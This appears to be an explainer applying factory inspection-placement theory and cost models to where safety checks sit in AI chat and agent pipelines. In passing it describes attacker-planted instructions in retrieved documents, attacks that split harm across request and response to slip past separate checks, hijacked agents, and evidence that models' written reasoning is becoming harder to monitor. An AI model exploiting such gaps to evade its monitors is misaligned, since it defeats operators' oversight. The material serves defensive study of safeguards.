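# Using inspection theory to place safety checks in AI generation pipelines

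## What it means to place a check in a generation pipeline

A generation pipeline is the sequence of steps from a user's request, through an AI model's internal computation, to a response or an action in the world. The model is usually a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Because these models sometimes produce harmful material, the companies that run them add checks. A check is an automatic or human test that can pass, block, or correct what is in the pipeline, or escalate it to a more careful test. Most automatic checks are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell harmful text from harmless text.

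Placing a check in a generation pipeline means choosing when it runs. Early on, the operator has spent little and no harm has happened yet, but there is little evidence to judge by. Waiting provides much more evidence, but by then the operator has spent more money and the harm may already have happened. Factories face much the same choice when they decide where along a production line to station inspectors, and operations researchers have modelled that choice since the 1960s. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) applies this work to AI systems that reason in many steps.

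### One request through a chat system

Suppose someone asks a shop's online assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. An input check has access to the question and any attachments. It runs before the assistant generates an answer, so the operator has paid only for the check, but there is no answer to examine yet. That matters here because the same question can lead to a warning or to a set of instructions.

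*Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes a simple arrangement from the software company Red Hat. A routing program sends the request to a detector for hateful and profane text. If the detector flags the request, the user gets a warning and the model never receives it. Otherwise the model answers, a detector examines the answer, and the user gets either the answer or a warning. Which check blocks the exchange can also affect what the customer pays. According to *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, if the input check blocks a request, the customer pays only for that check. If the output check blocks the response, the customer pays for both checks and for generating the response.

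An early check avoids wasted generation only if it finishes before the model starts. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs the input check and the model at the same time by default, to save time. According to the *Guardrails* page of OpenAI's developer documentation, the model may have used tokens or even run tools before the check flags the input.

Many assistants next search a company's files or the web and add what they find to the model's input. An input check on the user's message alone does not cover these documents, which may be confidential or may contain instructions that an attacker planted to redirect the model. *Guardrail Types*, which documents NVIDIA's software for building checks, therefore includes a separate check on retrieved passages before the model reads them. By then the operator has paid for a search, but the model has not yet produced an answer to check.

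The model now processes all this text. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, start from the simplest kind, which computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

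Here x is the list of activations at one token, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm. The probe learns w and b in training. The model has to compute x anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It cannot use words the model has not yet written. It also requires access to the model's internals, and *PGuard* (2026), which proposes a check of this kind, notes that reading activations during generation makes the model more complicated to serve.

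Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A check on this text can catch a plan before any of it reaches the user, though the model has already used the compute needed to produce the reasoning. The reasoning may not remain a good guide for long. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that some kinds of training can increase a model's control over what it writes there. They expect it to become harder to monitor models through their written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests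 before release.

Most chat systems show the answer as the model generates it, token by token. A check at this stage has only part of the response and must judge where the rest is going. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) treats this as forecasting. Its classifier estimates how harmful the likely continuations are, without waiting for a violation to appear. The operator must also decide whether the user waits for the check. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* offers both options. Synchronous mode holds each chunk of text until the check has scanned it. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks only the ones that follow a detection. Holding chunks does not entirely prevent users from seeing harmful text, because the harm can become clear only in the fifth chunk, after the user has read the first four. Redpanda, a data-infrastructure company, tells its customers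 that its gateway does not recall text from earlier batches.

An output check that runs once the response is complete can read all of it, but by then the operator has paid for the whole generation. If the system has held the text back, the check can still prevent all of the harm, but the user waits longer before seeing any text.

An output check reads only the response, while an exchange check also reads the request, which can show what a phrase like "mix these two" refers to. An exchange check can start before the response is complete. The version that Cunningham and colleagues built assesses the request first, then reads the response in batches of tokens as the model writes it.

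### When the system acts

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a mail program, a payment service or a command line. Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a duplicate order and tell the supplier. The model proposes a call to the order system, the system executes it, and the model reads the result as new text. These steps repeat until the task is finished.

A check just before a tool call has the tool's name, its arguments and the history so far, but not the result. A check just after the call has the result, but by then the tool has already acted. In OpenAI's toolkit, the later check can replace the tool's output with a rejection message, which keeps bad text away from the model but does not undo what the tool did. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, a study from Microsoft and the research company Goodfire, that a check on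 the final response cannot prevent tool actions that ran before it.

Judging an action also requires different information from judging a text. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a machine. An ordinary content classifier's verdict will depend on the words around the command, but the important fact is that nobody can undo the deletion. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends human approval for such steps. The run stops and saves its state, a person approves or rejects the call, and the same run resumes.

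When one agent hands work to another, the same checks do not automatically apply. In the same toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that produces the final answer, so agents in between get neither. Tool checks run whenever any agent calls the tool, but only if the tool is a function the developer has defined. They do not cover the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files, which are among the tools that can do the most damage.

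The last place to put a check is after the session has finished. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that score the records of finished sessions and send suspicious ones to an analyst. Such a detector has more complete evidence than any earlier check, but it catches attacks only after they have succeeded.

### Two kinds of error

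A check's miss rate is the share of harmful items it passes, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Most automatic checks produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the check flags an item. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

Neither rate gives the share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call precision. That depends on how common harm is. If π is the share of items that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

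precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

The table applies this to 100,000 items and a check that misses 10% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Harmful items in 100,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

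The check is equally good in every row. When one item in a thousand is harmful, eleven out of twelve flagged items are harmless, because harmless items are so much more common. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a computer site with a million log records a day, twenty of which came from real intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it missed 30% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. When harm is rare, then, the share of alarms that are real depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Axelsson expected that a security officer who received mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore them all.

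The same arithmetic applies to AI. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, so it scores a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one about 88% of the time. When 2% of sessions contained attacks, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

The base rate of harm depends on what counts as harm. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes about 8% of user queries are malicious, a figure from datasets published in 2023 and 2024 that cover misuse in general. Cunningham and colleagues screen only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their system flags 0.05% of real traffic. An operator who used 8% as the base rate for weapons requests would badly overestimate how many flags were correct.

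A check's position also changes the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests running checks only at high-value decision points, such as a large bank transfer, where attacks make up more of the traffic. A cascade has a similar effect. A first check, which uses little compute, screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious items to a second check that uses more. For the row with 100 harmful items, suppose the first check misses 5% of them and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The second check then receives 95 harmful and 9,990 harmless items, which is about a tenth of the original traffic, and harm is more than nine times as common among them. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, the first check is an activation probe with two thresholds, and a language model classifies the items that score between them.

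Cascades have two drawbacks. The five harmful items that the first check missed never reach the second. The harmless items that do reach it are the ones that look harmful, so its false-alarm rate on them will probably be higher than usual. Abbasi and colleagues found that their detector's precision varied between 0.039 and 0.117 when they changed the proportion of harmless but suspicious-looking sessions.

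### The factory comparison

Emadi treats a model's partial solution as a workpiece on a production line, and a test of the finished answer as the final inspection. The other terms from inspection theory also apply fairly easily.

| In a factory | In a generation pipeline |
|---|---|
| Stage | A step that changes what is in the pipeline, such as retrieval, generation or a tool call |
| Defect | Harmful content, or a harmful action in preparation |
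| Inspection station | A check |
| Scrap | A blocked request or response, along with the computing already spent on it |
| Rework | Correction of a flagged item, followed by another check |
| Escaped defect | An escape: a harmful response or action that passes every check and takes effect |

Rework is less common than scrap, but Hu and colleagues built a pipeline that uses it. A model rewrites a flagged response, and the filter screens the new version once. If the filter flags that version too, the system blocks it.

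Some features of AI pipelines fit the factory model badly. For example, a request and a response may each look harmless alone but be harmful together. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks of this kind against checks that read the two separately. Emadi mentions a similar problem in factories, where inspectors can test some components only after assembly. But unlike these attacks, faulty factory components are not usually designed to pass each separate test.

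A well-trained model also often refuses harmful requests without any check, unlike a factory stage, which would machine a cracked casting anyway. A harmful request is therefore a poor predictor of a harmful response, and an input check that blocks the request may not have prevented a harmful response. Hu and colleagues attribute part of their results to this.

The worst mismatch between inspection theory and AI pipelines may be that some users try to get past the checks, whereas cracks in metal do not change in response to inspection. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic can be far too low once attackers find the kinds of harmful items that a check misses, and they need to find them only once. Few researchers test for this. Of the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, one included attackers who adapt to the detector.

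### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical models show what follows from assumptions, such as how harmful a missed defect must be before a check is worthwhile, but not whether the assumptions hold. Emadi's argument is partly a criticism of one such assumption. Older inspection models assumed that enough final inspections would eventually reveal the quality of any stage, but Emadi proves that in long processes the signal from early stages can fade too fast for that.

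The error rates in such models come from detector measurements, in which a researcher runs a check on labelled examples and counts its mistakes. These rates sometimes apply to little beyond those examples. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items, far more than any operator should expect. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on a second. These measurements also leave out the model behind the check, so they don't show how many flagged requests that model would have refused anyway.

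Experiments on placement test the filter together with the model. Hu and colleagues keep the model's answers and the filter fixed, change where the filter sits, and count what the user receives. This is the most direct evidence on placement, but there is little of it, and it holds for the traffic in the experiment. Their main test set has 1,250 single-turn conversations, with prompts written by annotators and a deliberately high share of harmful ones, so the comparison between positions may carry over to a real product but the rates will not.

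Deployed systems show what companies can afford to run and how often checks raise false alarms at real base rates. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% false-alarm rate by running the classifiers on live traffic without letting them act on it. Misses are harder to measure because they raise no flag and nobody labels the traffic that passed. The same team had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours to estimate misses. This gives some indication of how hard the system is to break, but it doesn't give a miss rate for ordinary use.

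## How factories decide where to inspect

A simple case is a factory with one production step and one place to inspect. A fraction p of its items are defective. Inspecting an item costs c, and repairing a defect that the inspector finds costs r. A defective item that reaches a customer costs L, which includes the replacement and some lost goodwill. We assume for now that the inspector never makes a mistake.

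If the factory inspects a randomly chosen fraction x of its items, the expected cost per item is

x(c + pr) + (1 − x)pL = pL + x[c − p(L − r)]

The expression in square brackets does not depend on x. If it is negative, every extra inspection saves money, so the factory should inspect everything. If it is positive, every extra inspection loses money, so the factory should inspect nothing. Full inspection therefore pays when

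p(L − r) > c

that is, when the defect rate times the loss avoided is greater than the cost of inspection. The break-even defect rate is c/(L − r). If inspection costs $1, a repair $10 and an escaped defect $100, break-even is about 1.1%. At a defect rate of 3%, full inspection costs $1.30 per item and no inspection costs $3.00. At 0.5%, full inspection costs $1.05 and no inspection costs 50 cents.

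Many managers know this as the all-or-none rule of W. Edwards Deming, an American quality consultant. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) traces it to Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*, which applies it to parts arriving from a supplier. Deming writes k₁ for the cost of inspecting a part and k₂ for the cost of letting a bad part into production. The factory should inspect nothing if even the worst deliveries have a defect rate below k₁/k₂, and everything if even the best deliveries have a rate above it. When some deliveries fall below the ratio and others above it, a small sample from each can pay for itself by helping to show which side that delivery is on.

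The rule depends on every escaped defect costing the same. If a customer tolerates a few bad parts but cancels the contract after ten, the cost is no longer linear in x, and inspecting only some of the items may be best.

### From one stage to a whole line

Operations researchers had proved a version of this for whole production lines two decades before Deming's book. In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) varied both where items are inspected and what share is inspected at each point. They showed that the cheapest plan is to inspect either all items or none at each possible station. According to Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, their proof covers defects that ruin an item, and Leon White of MIT extended the result to repairable defects in 1966.

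This result still holds when stations affect each other. Inspecting more items early leaves fewer defects to find later, so the formula for total cost multiplies the shares inspected at different stations. But each share appears only to the first power, so if the planner fixes every share except one, cost is again a straight line in the remaining share. Moving that share to 0% or 100%, whichever costs less, cannot make the plan worse. Repeating this at each station turns any plan into an all-or-none plan that costs no more.

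A line with n possible stations then has 2ⁿ plans to compare, which is 1,024 plans for ten stations and about 281 trillion for 48. In *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, White (1969) treated the choice as a search for the shortest route on a map, which avoided comparing the plans one by one.

The map has a point for the start of the line, each possible station and the end. An arrow runs from each point to every later one. The arrow from station 3 to station 7, for example, means the factory inspects at 3, skips 4, 5 and 6, and inspects again at 7. Its length is the added cost of the inspection at 7, any repairs, and the work wasted on items already beyond repair. Every route from start to end is an inspection plan, and the shortest route is the cheapest plan.

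This works because a perfect inspector at station 3 removes every defect introduced up to that point, so the cost of the next stretch does not depend on what happened earlier. A map for 48 stages needs only 1,225 arrows. Trippi, whose thesis White supervised, solved one that size in just over two minutes on an IBM 7094, about a third of it setup time. If the factory has only a few inspectors, the planner can stack copies of the map, one for each inspector, and make every arrow lead to the next copy.

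The hard part is assigning the correct cost to each arrow. Kao (1976), in *Comments on "Shortest Route Models for Allocation of Inspection Effort"*, pointed out that White left out the cost of continuing to work on ruined items after the last inspection. Correcting this changed some of the costs in White's example but not the best plan.

### A three-stage line worked backwards

Suppose a factory cuts, drills and assembles a product. Drilling costs $4 per item and assembly $30. Cutting ruins 5% of items, drilling 1% and assembly 2%. Inspection costs $1 per item at any point, and the inspector scraps every ruined item because none can be repaired. An escaped defect costs $100 in total, including the work wasted on it.

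The planner starts with the last decision, whether to inspect an item before shipping it. An item that passed inspection after drilling has a 2% chance of being ruined in assembly. Shipping it without another inspection would cost $2 on average, and inspecting it would cost $1, so the factory should inspect. The planner then uses this $1 as the item's remaining cost when deciding what to do one stage earlier.

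| Item last passed inspection | Next inspection | Expected further cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| After drilling | After assembly | $1.00 |
| After drilling | None | 0.02 × $100 = $2.00 |
| After cutting | After drilling | $1 + 0.99 × $1.00 = $1.99 |
| After cutting | After assembly | $1 + 0.01 × $30 = $1.30 |
| After cutting | None | 0.0298 × $100 = $2.98 |
| Never | After cutting | $1 + 0.95 × $1.30 = $2.24 |
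| Never | After drilling | $1 + 0.05 × $4 + 0.9405 × $1.00 = $2.14 |
| Never | After assembly | $1 + 0.05 × $4 + 0.0595 × $30 = $2.99 |
| Never | None | 0.0783 × $100 = $7.83 |

The cheapest plan is to inspect after drilling and again after assembly, for $2.14 per item. The inspection after drilling stops the factory from spending $30 on items that are already ruined. Inspecting after every stage would cost $2.89, only ten cents less than a single inspection at the end.

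The best plan depends on the cost of assembly. If assembly costs less than $15, the factory should inspect only at the end. Between $15 and about $20, it should add an inspection after cutting, and above that, it should do this added inspection after drilling instead. Inspecting after drilling catches the 1% of items that drilling ruins, which is worth more as assembly gets more expensive.

Trippi's 48-stage example shows how much placement matters on a longer line. Each stage costs 20 cents per item, ruins 2% of items and gives another 5% a fault that costs $2 to repair. A defective item that leaves the factory costs $20. Trippi found these costs for a batch of 1,000:

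| Number of stations | Inspection after stages | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $19,386 |
| 1 | 48 | $4,548 |
| 2 | 22, 48 | $3,775 |
| 4 | 10, 21, 34, 48 | $3,580 |
| 8 | Every 5 to 7 stages | $3,662 |
| 10 | Every 4 or 5 stages | $3,740 |

The final inspection alone provides 94% of the possible saving. Four stations are best, but eight cost only 2% more. When Trippi tried four ways of spacing six stations, the total cost varied by less than 0.1%.

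The stages in this example are identical, so the result may not apply where stages differ. Trippi then made the cost of processing rise steadily, from 15 cents at the first stage to $2.50 at the last. The best plan now had 18 stations, closer together towards the end, and a factory limited to three stations would have paid almost twice as much. The best number of stations can also change suddenly. In a ten-stage example, it fell from ten to five when the fixed cost of running a station rose past about $17 per batch.

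### Inspectors who make mistakes

Real inspectors miss some defects and reject some good items. Let q be the probability that an item is defective when it reaches the inspector, m the miss rate, f the false-alarm rate and s the cost of rejecting a good item. Inspection now pays when

q(1 − m)(L − r) > c + (1 − q)fs

Misses reduce the saving on the left, and false alarms add to the cost on the right.

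An item that passes may still be defective. The new probability is the chance that an item is defective and passes, divided by the chance that any item passes:

q′ = qm / [qm + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

If 1% of items are defective, and the inspector misses 20% of defects and rejects 2% of good items, then the defect rate among the items that continue, q′, is 0.002/0.9722, or about 0.2%. This is about a fifth of the rate before inspection. If the next stage damages a fraction p of good items, the defect rate rises to q′ + (1 − q′)p before the next inspection.

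The update shows why a second check is often worth much less than the first. Suppose inspection costs $1, catching a defect saves $1,000 and rejecting a good item costs $50. The first inspection saves $8 per item on average and costs about $2. A second inspection of the items that passed, with the same error rates, also costs about $2 but saves only $1.65. The $1.65 figure assumes that the second inspector's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both tend to overlook the same kind of crack, the second inspection saves even less.

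When inspectors are imperfect, the planner can no longer describe an item just by where it last passed inspection, and has to track q, which can be anything from 0 to 1. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (Eppen and Hurst, 1974) solves this version with dynamic programming, the method of working backwards used above. It shows that the lowest achievable cost at every stage is a piecewise linear and concave function of q, so a plot of cost against q is a chain of straight segments that become less steep as q rises.

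To see where this shape comes from, suppose an escaped defect costs $100 and the factory has two tests, with no production work between them. The quick test costs $1 and misses half of all defects. The thorough test comes afterwards, costs $3 and misses 10%. Neither test rejects good items, and scrapping a defective one costs nothing.

| Plan | Expected cost per item, in dollars | Cheapest when q is |
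|---|---|---|
| No test | 100q | Below 2% |
| Quick test only | 1 + 50q | 2% to 5% |
| Thorough test only | 3 + 10q | 5% to 15% |
| Both tests | 4 + 3.5q | Above 15% |

The cost of each plan is a straight line in q, because it is q times the cost for a defective item plus (1 − q) times the cost for a good one. The factory chooses the plan with the lowest line at each value of q, and these lowest pieces form the chain of segments.

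Eppen and Hurst found that the best policy usually, but not always, has one range of suspicion where the factory inspects and one where it doesn't. Here the factory should use the quick test between 2% and 5%, skip it between 5% and 15%, and use it again above 15%. In the middle range, the thorough test is worth its price and leaves too few defects to justify the quick one as well. The value of an early check therefore depends on which checks come later, as well as on how suspicious the item is.

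These calculations treat error rates as constant, but people get tired and instruments drift. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, compared inspectors whose error rates are known and constant with inspectors whose performance varies at random. They measured the cost per good unit that the customer accepts. Under some conditions, the constant error rate had a large effect on this cost and on how many inspection stations the factory should have and where to put them. Random variation around that rate made little difference.

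This is roughly what the formulas would predict. The cost of a single inspection depends linearly on the miss rate, so if an inspector misses 10% of defects on good days and 30% on equally common bad days, only the average of 20% matters. Variation matters more when two inspectors have their bad days together. If their good and bad days are independent, 4% of defects get past both inspectors. If they coincide, 1% get past both on good days and 9% on bad days, which averages 5%, a quarter more.

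### Where to put the stations

The models support several rules of thumb, though each rule has conditions.

Factories should inspect before an expensive step, especially if earlier steps ruin many items. This avoids wasting work on ruined items, so it saves less if factories can recover the value of that work in other ways. Trippi notes that the best plan has fewer inspection stations when scrapped items sell for more. The rule also assumes that an inspector can already see the defect. *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly* (Chevalier and Wein, 1997) studied a Hewlett-Packard plant where later tests could find subtler faults, which is a reason to wait.

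The same reasoning applies before a step that is hard to undo. In Trippi's model, the cost of repairing a defect can depend on where the inspector finds it, and if that cost rises along the line, the best plan tends to have more inspection stations. If a step is irreversible, a defect can't be repaired afterward, so the decision to skip the inspection must account for the whole loss L. An AI agent's tool call can be irreversible.

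Some steps hide defects. Trippi gives the example of an assembly that is easy to test until workers fit its outer casing and impossible to test afterwards. Inspecting before the casing goes on makes sense if the defect matters enough to justify the test. The shortest-route model may instead place the inspection after the casing is on, because it assumes that each inspector looks for every type of defect that has arisen since the last inspection. The planner can prevent this by giving that later station an infinite cost, but then no one can inspect there for other defects that are still visible.

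It also makes sense to inspect after a step that creates many defects, because a higher q makes a check more valuable. To find those steps, the factory has to know how many defects each one creates. Trippi warned that few factories have such records, and that line workers may work differently while someone collects the data.

Most lines also need a final inspection. Trippi expected it to be part of the best plan in most real factories, because moving the last inspection one stage earlier would miss everything the final stage damages. A final inspection is unnecessary only if defects are very rare or cost little when they escape.

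When one station runs several tests, their order matters too. Trippi proves that an inspector who stops as soon as a test finds the item is ruined should start with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of finding such a defect. For example, a $1 test that rejects 10% of items should come before a 20-cent test that rejects 1%, because this order costs an average of $1.18 per item and the reverse costs $1.19. The rule assumes that the tests make no mistakes and that the defects are independent. *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations* (1991) treats order and placement together and also allows for errors in inspection and repair.

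Most of these rules ignore how long inspection takes. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) criticises the traditional all-or-none models for leaving out the extra load that inspection and repair put on a production line. If a queue builds up in front of the inspector, each additional inspection delays more items than the one before. Cost then rises faster than the number of inspections, so it may be best to inspect only some items.

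### Improving the process instead

A common objection to inspection is that factories should prevent defects instead. Deming, despite his all-or-none rule, told managers to stop depending on inspection for quality. The telephone manufacturer Western Electric took a middle position, writing in its quality handbook that regular checks on the process almost always lead to steadily better quality and lower costs, but that a factory also has to inspect its products to get satisfactory quality at the lowest cost.

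The one-stage formula shows how inspection and better machines compete. The factory from the beginning of this section has a defect rate of 3% and pays $1.30 per item with full inspection. If better machines cut the defect rate to 2%, its cost falls by just 10 cents per item, because it still has to inspect everything and saves only on repairs. If they cut it to 0.5%, the factory can stop inspecting, and its cost falls to 50 cents per item. An improvement is worth much more if it takes the defect rate below break-even. Without inspection, going from 3% to 2% would have saved $1 per item, so a factory that already inspects well has less reason to improve its machines.

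Training an AI model to refuse harmful requests is the closest equivalent to using better machines in a factory, and it lowers the value of checks in the same way.

At least two models compare process improvement and inspection directly: Ballou and Pazer's *Process improvement versus enhanced inspection in optimised systems* (1985) and Deliman and Feldman's *Optimization of process improvement and inspection location for serial manufacturing* (1996). According to the survey *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011), Ballou and Pazer's inspectors can both miss defects and reject good items, while Deliman and Feldman's inspectors make only one kind of error, missing defects. Leaving out false rejections makes inspection look cheaper than it is, which favours inspection over improvement.

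Inspection can also complement process improvement by showing a factory which process to improve. Trippi suggested using inspection results to correct machines that drift out of tolerance, and thought work on this problem would probably be the most useful. Chevalier and Wein mentioned faster learning as a possible benefit of testing but did not try to estimate its value. Models that leave out this benefit will tend to recommend too little inspection, especially for a new process that engineers don't yet understand.

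### Larger problems and a real factory

Several surveys review this literature, beginning with those by Menipaz in 1978 and Raz in 1986. A more recent one is *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning* (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018). Shetwan and colleagues counted 62 papers and found that dynamic programming was the most common method, used in 29% of them. They also found that most of the analytical papers covered only three to five workstations, which they judged too few for practical use.

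They blame this partly on computing time. They tried every possible plan for lines of different lengths and estimated from the trend that doing so for 20 workstations would take 180 hours. For a line with ten workstations, they also tried only the 252 plans, out of 1,024, that had exactly five inspection stations. This took about a quarter of the time of a full search and gave a plan that cost about 3% more than the best one.

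Trippi solved a 48-stage problem in two minutes in 1968, while a problem with 20 workstations could take Shetwan and colleagues 180 hours in 2011, mostly because their methods and assumptions differed. Trippi assumed that each inspection checks without error for every defect introduced since the last one, so the planner never has to keep track of more than one earlier station. Shetwan and colleagues allowed for inspection errors and faulty rework, and they searched by brute force. Other models fall in between. *Optimal allocation of inspection effort over a finite planning horizon*, by Kogan and Raz, gives an algorithm for N stages with M possible inspection activities at each, and its running time grows only in proportion to NM² + N².

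Some extensions make the problem much harder. If an inspector at each station can look for any combination of defect types, the planner has to track which types earlier inspectors have covered. Lindsay developed such a model in a 1968 doctoral thesis, and Trippi judged it practical only for small problems. Factories where several lines meet in an assembly step are also hard to plan for, because the best plan for each branch may not be part of the best plan for the whole factory.

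A bigger weakness is that few people have tried the theory in a factory. Trippi wrote in 1968 that evidence from industry would be welcome. Almost thirty years later, Chevalier and Wein believed theirs was the first paper in this field to apply a model to an industrial facility.

The Hewlett-Packard plant made about 50 types of circuit board, and inspection accounted for roughly half of its manufacturing cost. Each board went through three tests. One measured the components individually, another ran the board under simulated working conditions, and the last tested the finished product. The managers vaguely suspected they were testing too much.

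Chevalier and Wein had a large amount of data but could not calculate the best policy. The quality of boards arriving at a test depends on what earlier tests removed, and the plant had always run every test on every board, so its records could not show how many defects would reach the later tests if it skipped an earlier one. They also ran an experiment with nearly 24,000 measurements to separate real differences between components from measurement error, but their estimates could still be wrong by about 50% in either direction. For all four inductors in the experiment, measurement error varied more than the components did, so the test could not tell good ones from bad ones.

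They settled for a rougher method that kept the plant's existing pass and fail limits and assumed that missed defects would rise in proportion to arriving defects. They then compared all eight combinations of the three tests for each of three types of board. The best combination was different for each type. One type didn't need the test under working conditions, another needed only that test, and the third didn't need the component test. The expected cost of testing, repairs and escaped defects fell by 20%, 23% and 6.5%.

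These savings are the model's estimates and were not taken from the plant's accounts. Hewlett-Packard's engineers used the model to evaluate test plans for new boards and dropped the component test for a number of them, although managers had been leaning towards keeping that test and dropping the one done under working conditions. The engineers believed the changes saved a significant amount of money, but too much else was changing for them to isolate the model's effect on costs or on failures after sale. After about two years, new products and boards had made the model obsolete, and the plant had nobody to update it.

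## The cost model applied to a chat system

An operator can compare layouts of checks in a chat system in much the same way as a factory compares inspection plans. For a given amount of traffic,

total cost = C − G + F × B + H × E

C is the compute that the checks use, and G is the generation cost saved when early checks block requests before the model responds. B is the number of false blocks, meaning harmless requests that go unanswered because of a check, and F is the cost of each one. E is the number of escapes, and H is the average cost of an escape. The formula leaves out the cost of generation, which is the same in every layout except for the saving G.

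### Six layouts compared

All the figures in this example are invented. A chat system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The model refuses 90% of the harmful ones and gives harmful answers to the other 100. Another 20 harmful responses come from harmless requests, such as a question about medicines that gets a dangerous answer. Generating a response costs 1 unit, and a false block costs 10. The operator can use three kinds of check:

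- An input check costs 0.05 per request. It catches 80% of harmful requests and flags 0.2% of harmless ones.
- An output check costs 0.1 per response. It catches 90% of harmful responses and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.
- A cascade starts with an activation probe that costs almost nothing. The probe catches 95% of harmful responses and sends 5% of all traffic to the output check. In the end the cascade blocks 0.05% of harmless traffic.

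With the input check alone, the operator spends 50,000 units on checking. The check blocks 800 harmful requests and about 2,000 harmless ones, which saves 2,800 units of generation but costs 20,000 in false blocks. The net cost is 67,200. The check stops 80 of the 100 harmful requests that the model would have answered, but almost none of the 20 harmful responses to harmless requests, so 40 escapes remain. The same method gives the other rows:

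| Layout | Checking compute | Generation saved | False blocks | Cost before harm | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Input only | 50,000 | 2,800 | 2,000 | 67,200 | 40 |
| Output only | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 110,000 | 12 |
| Both | 149,700 | 2,800 | 3,000 | 176,900 | 4 |
| Cascade | 5,000 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 | 17.4 |
| Input plus cascade | 55,000 | 2,800 | 2,500 | 77,200 | 5.8 |

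The escape figures assume that each check's misses are independent of the other checks' misses and of the model's refusals.

Which layout is cheapest depends on H. The cascade costs 10,000 units more than no checks and prevents 102.6 escapes, so it is worthwhile when H is above about 97 units. Adding the input check costs another 67,200 units and prevents 11.6 more escapes, which is worthwhile when H is above about 5,800. Replacing the cascade with a full output check costs another 99,700 and prevents only 1.8 more, so using both full checks is cheapest only when H is above about 55,000. If a response costs one cent to generate, the thresholds are roughly $1, $58 and $550. The operator doesn't need a precise value for H, because the cascade alone is cheapest over a sixtyfold range.

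The output check alone is never the cheapest option in this example, because it costs more than the input check plus the cascade and lets through twice as many harmful responses. The most likely exception is an operator that rents the model from another company and can't read its activations, which rules out a probe. For that operator, running no checks is cheapest up to an H of about 840, the input check alone up to about 1,500, the output check alone up to about 8,400, and both checks together above that. With a probe available, the output check alone becomes cheapest for some values of H if it costs less than about 0.028 per response, if the probe catches less than about 67% of harmful responses, or if a false block costs more than about 170 units.

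Blocking requests early saves too little generation to matter much here. The input check would have to block 5% of requests to break even on saved generation alone, but it blocks 0.28%. In the factory example, early inspection avoided expensive assembly work on the 6% of items that were already ruined. Harmful requests are much rarer than that, so an input check must be justified mainly by the harm it prevents.

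### When two checks miss the same things

The layout with both full checks has only four escapes because the input check is assumed to catch 80% of the harmful requests whose responses the output check would miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows how much can depend on such an assumption. If ten safety techniques each fail independently one time in ten, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times.

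Suppose two checks have miss rates m₁ and m₂ on the same harmful items. The share that both miss is

joint miss = m₁m₂ + r√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

where r is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are independent, r is zero and the joint miss rate is just the product. If the checks tend to miss the same items, r is positive.

In the example, m₁ is 0.2 and m₂ is 0.1, so the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.12r. This rate can't be higher than 0.1, the output check's own miss rate, so r can't be higher than two thirds. The table shows how the layout with both checks performs as r rises. The table includes the two escapes that come from harmless requests and get past the output check. The last column gives the value of H above which adding the input check to the output check is worthwhile.

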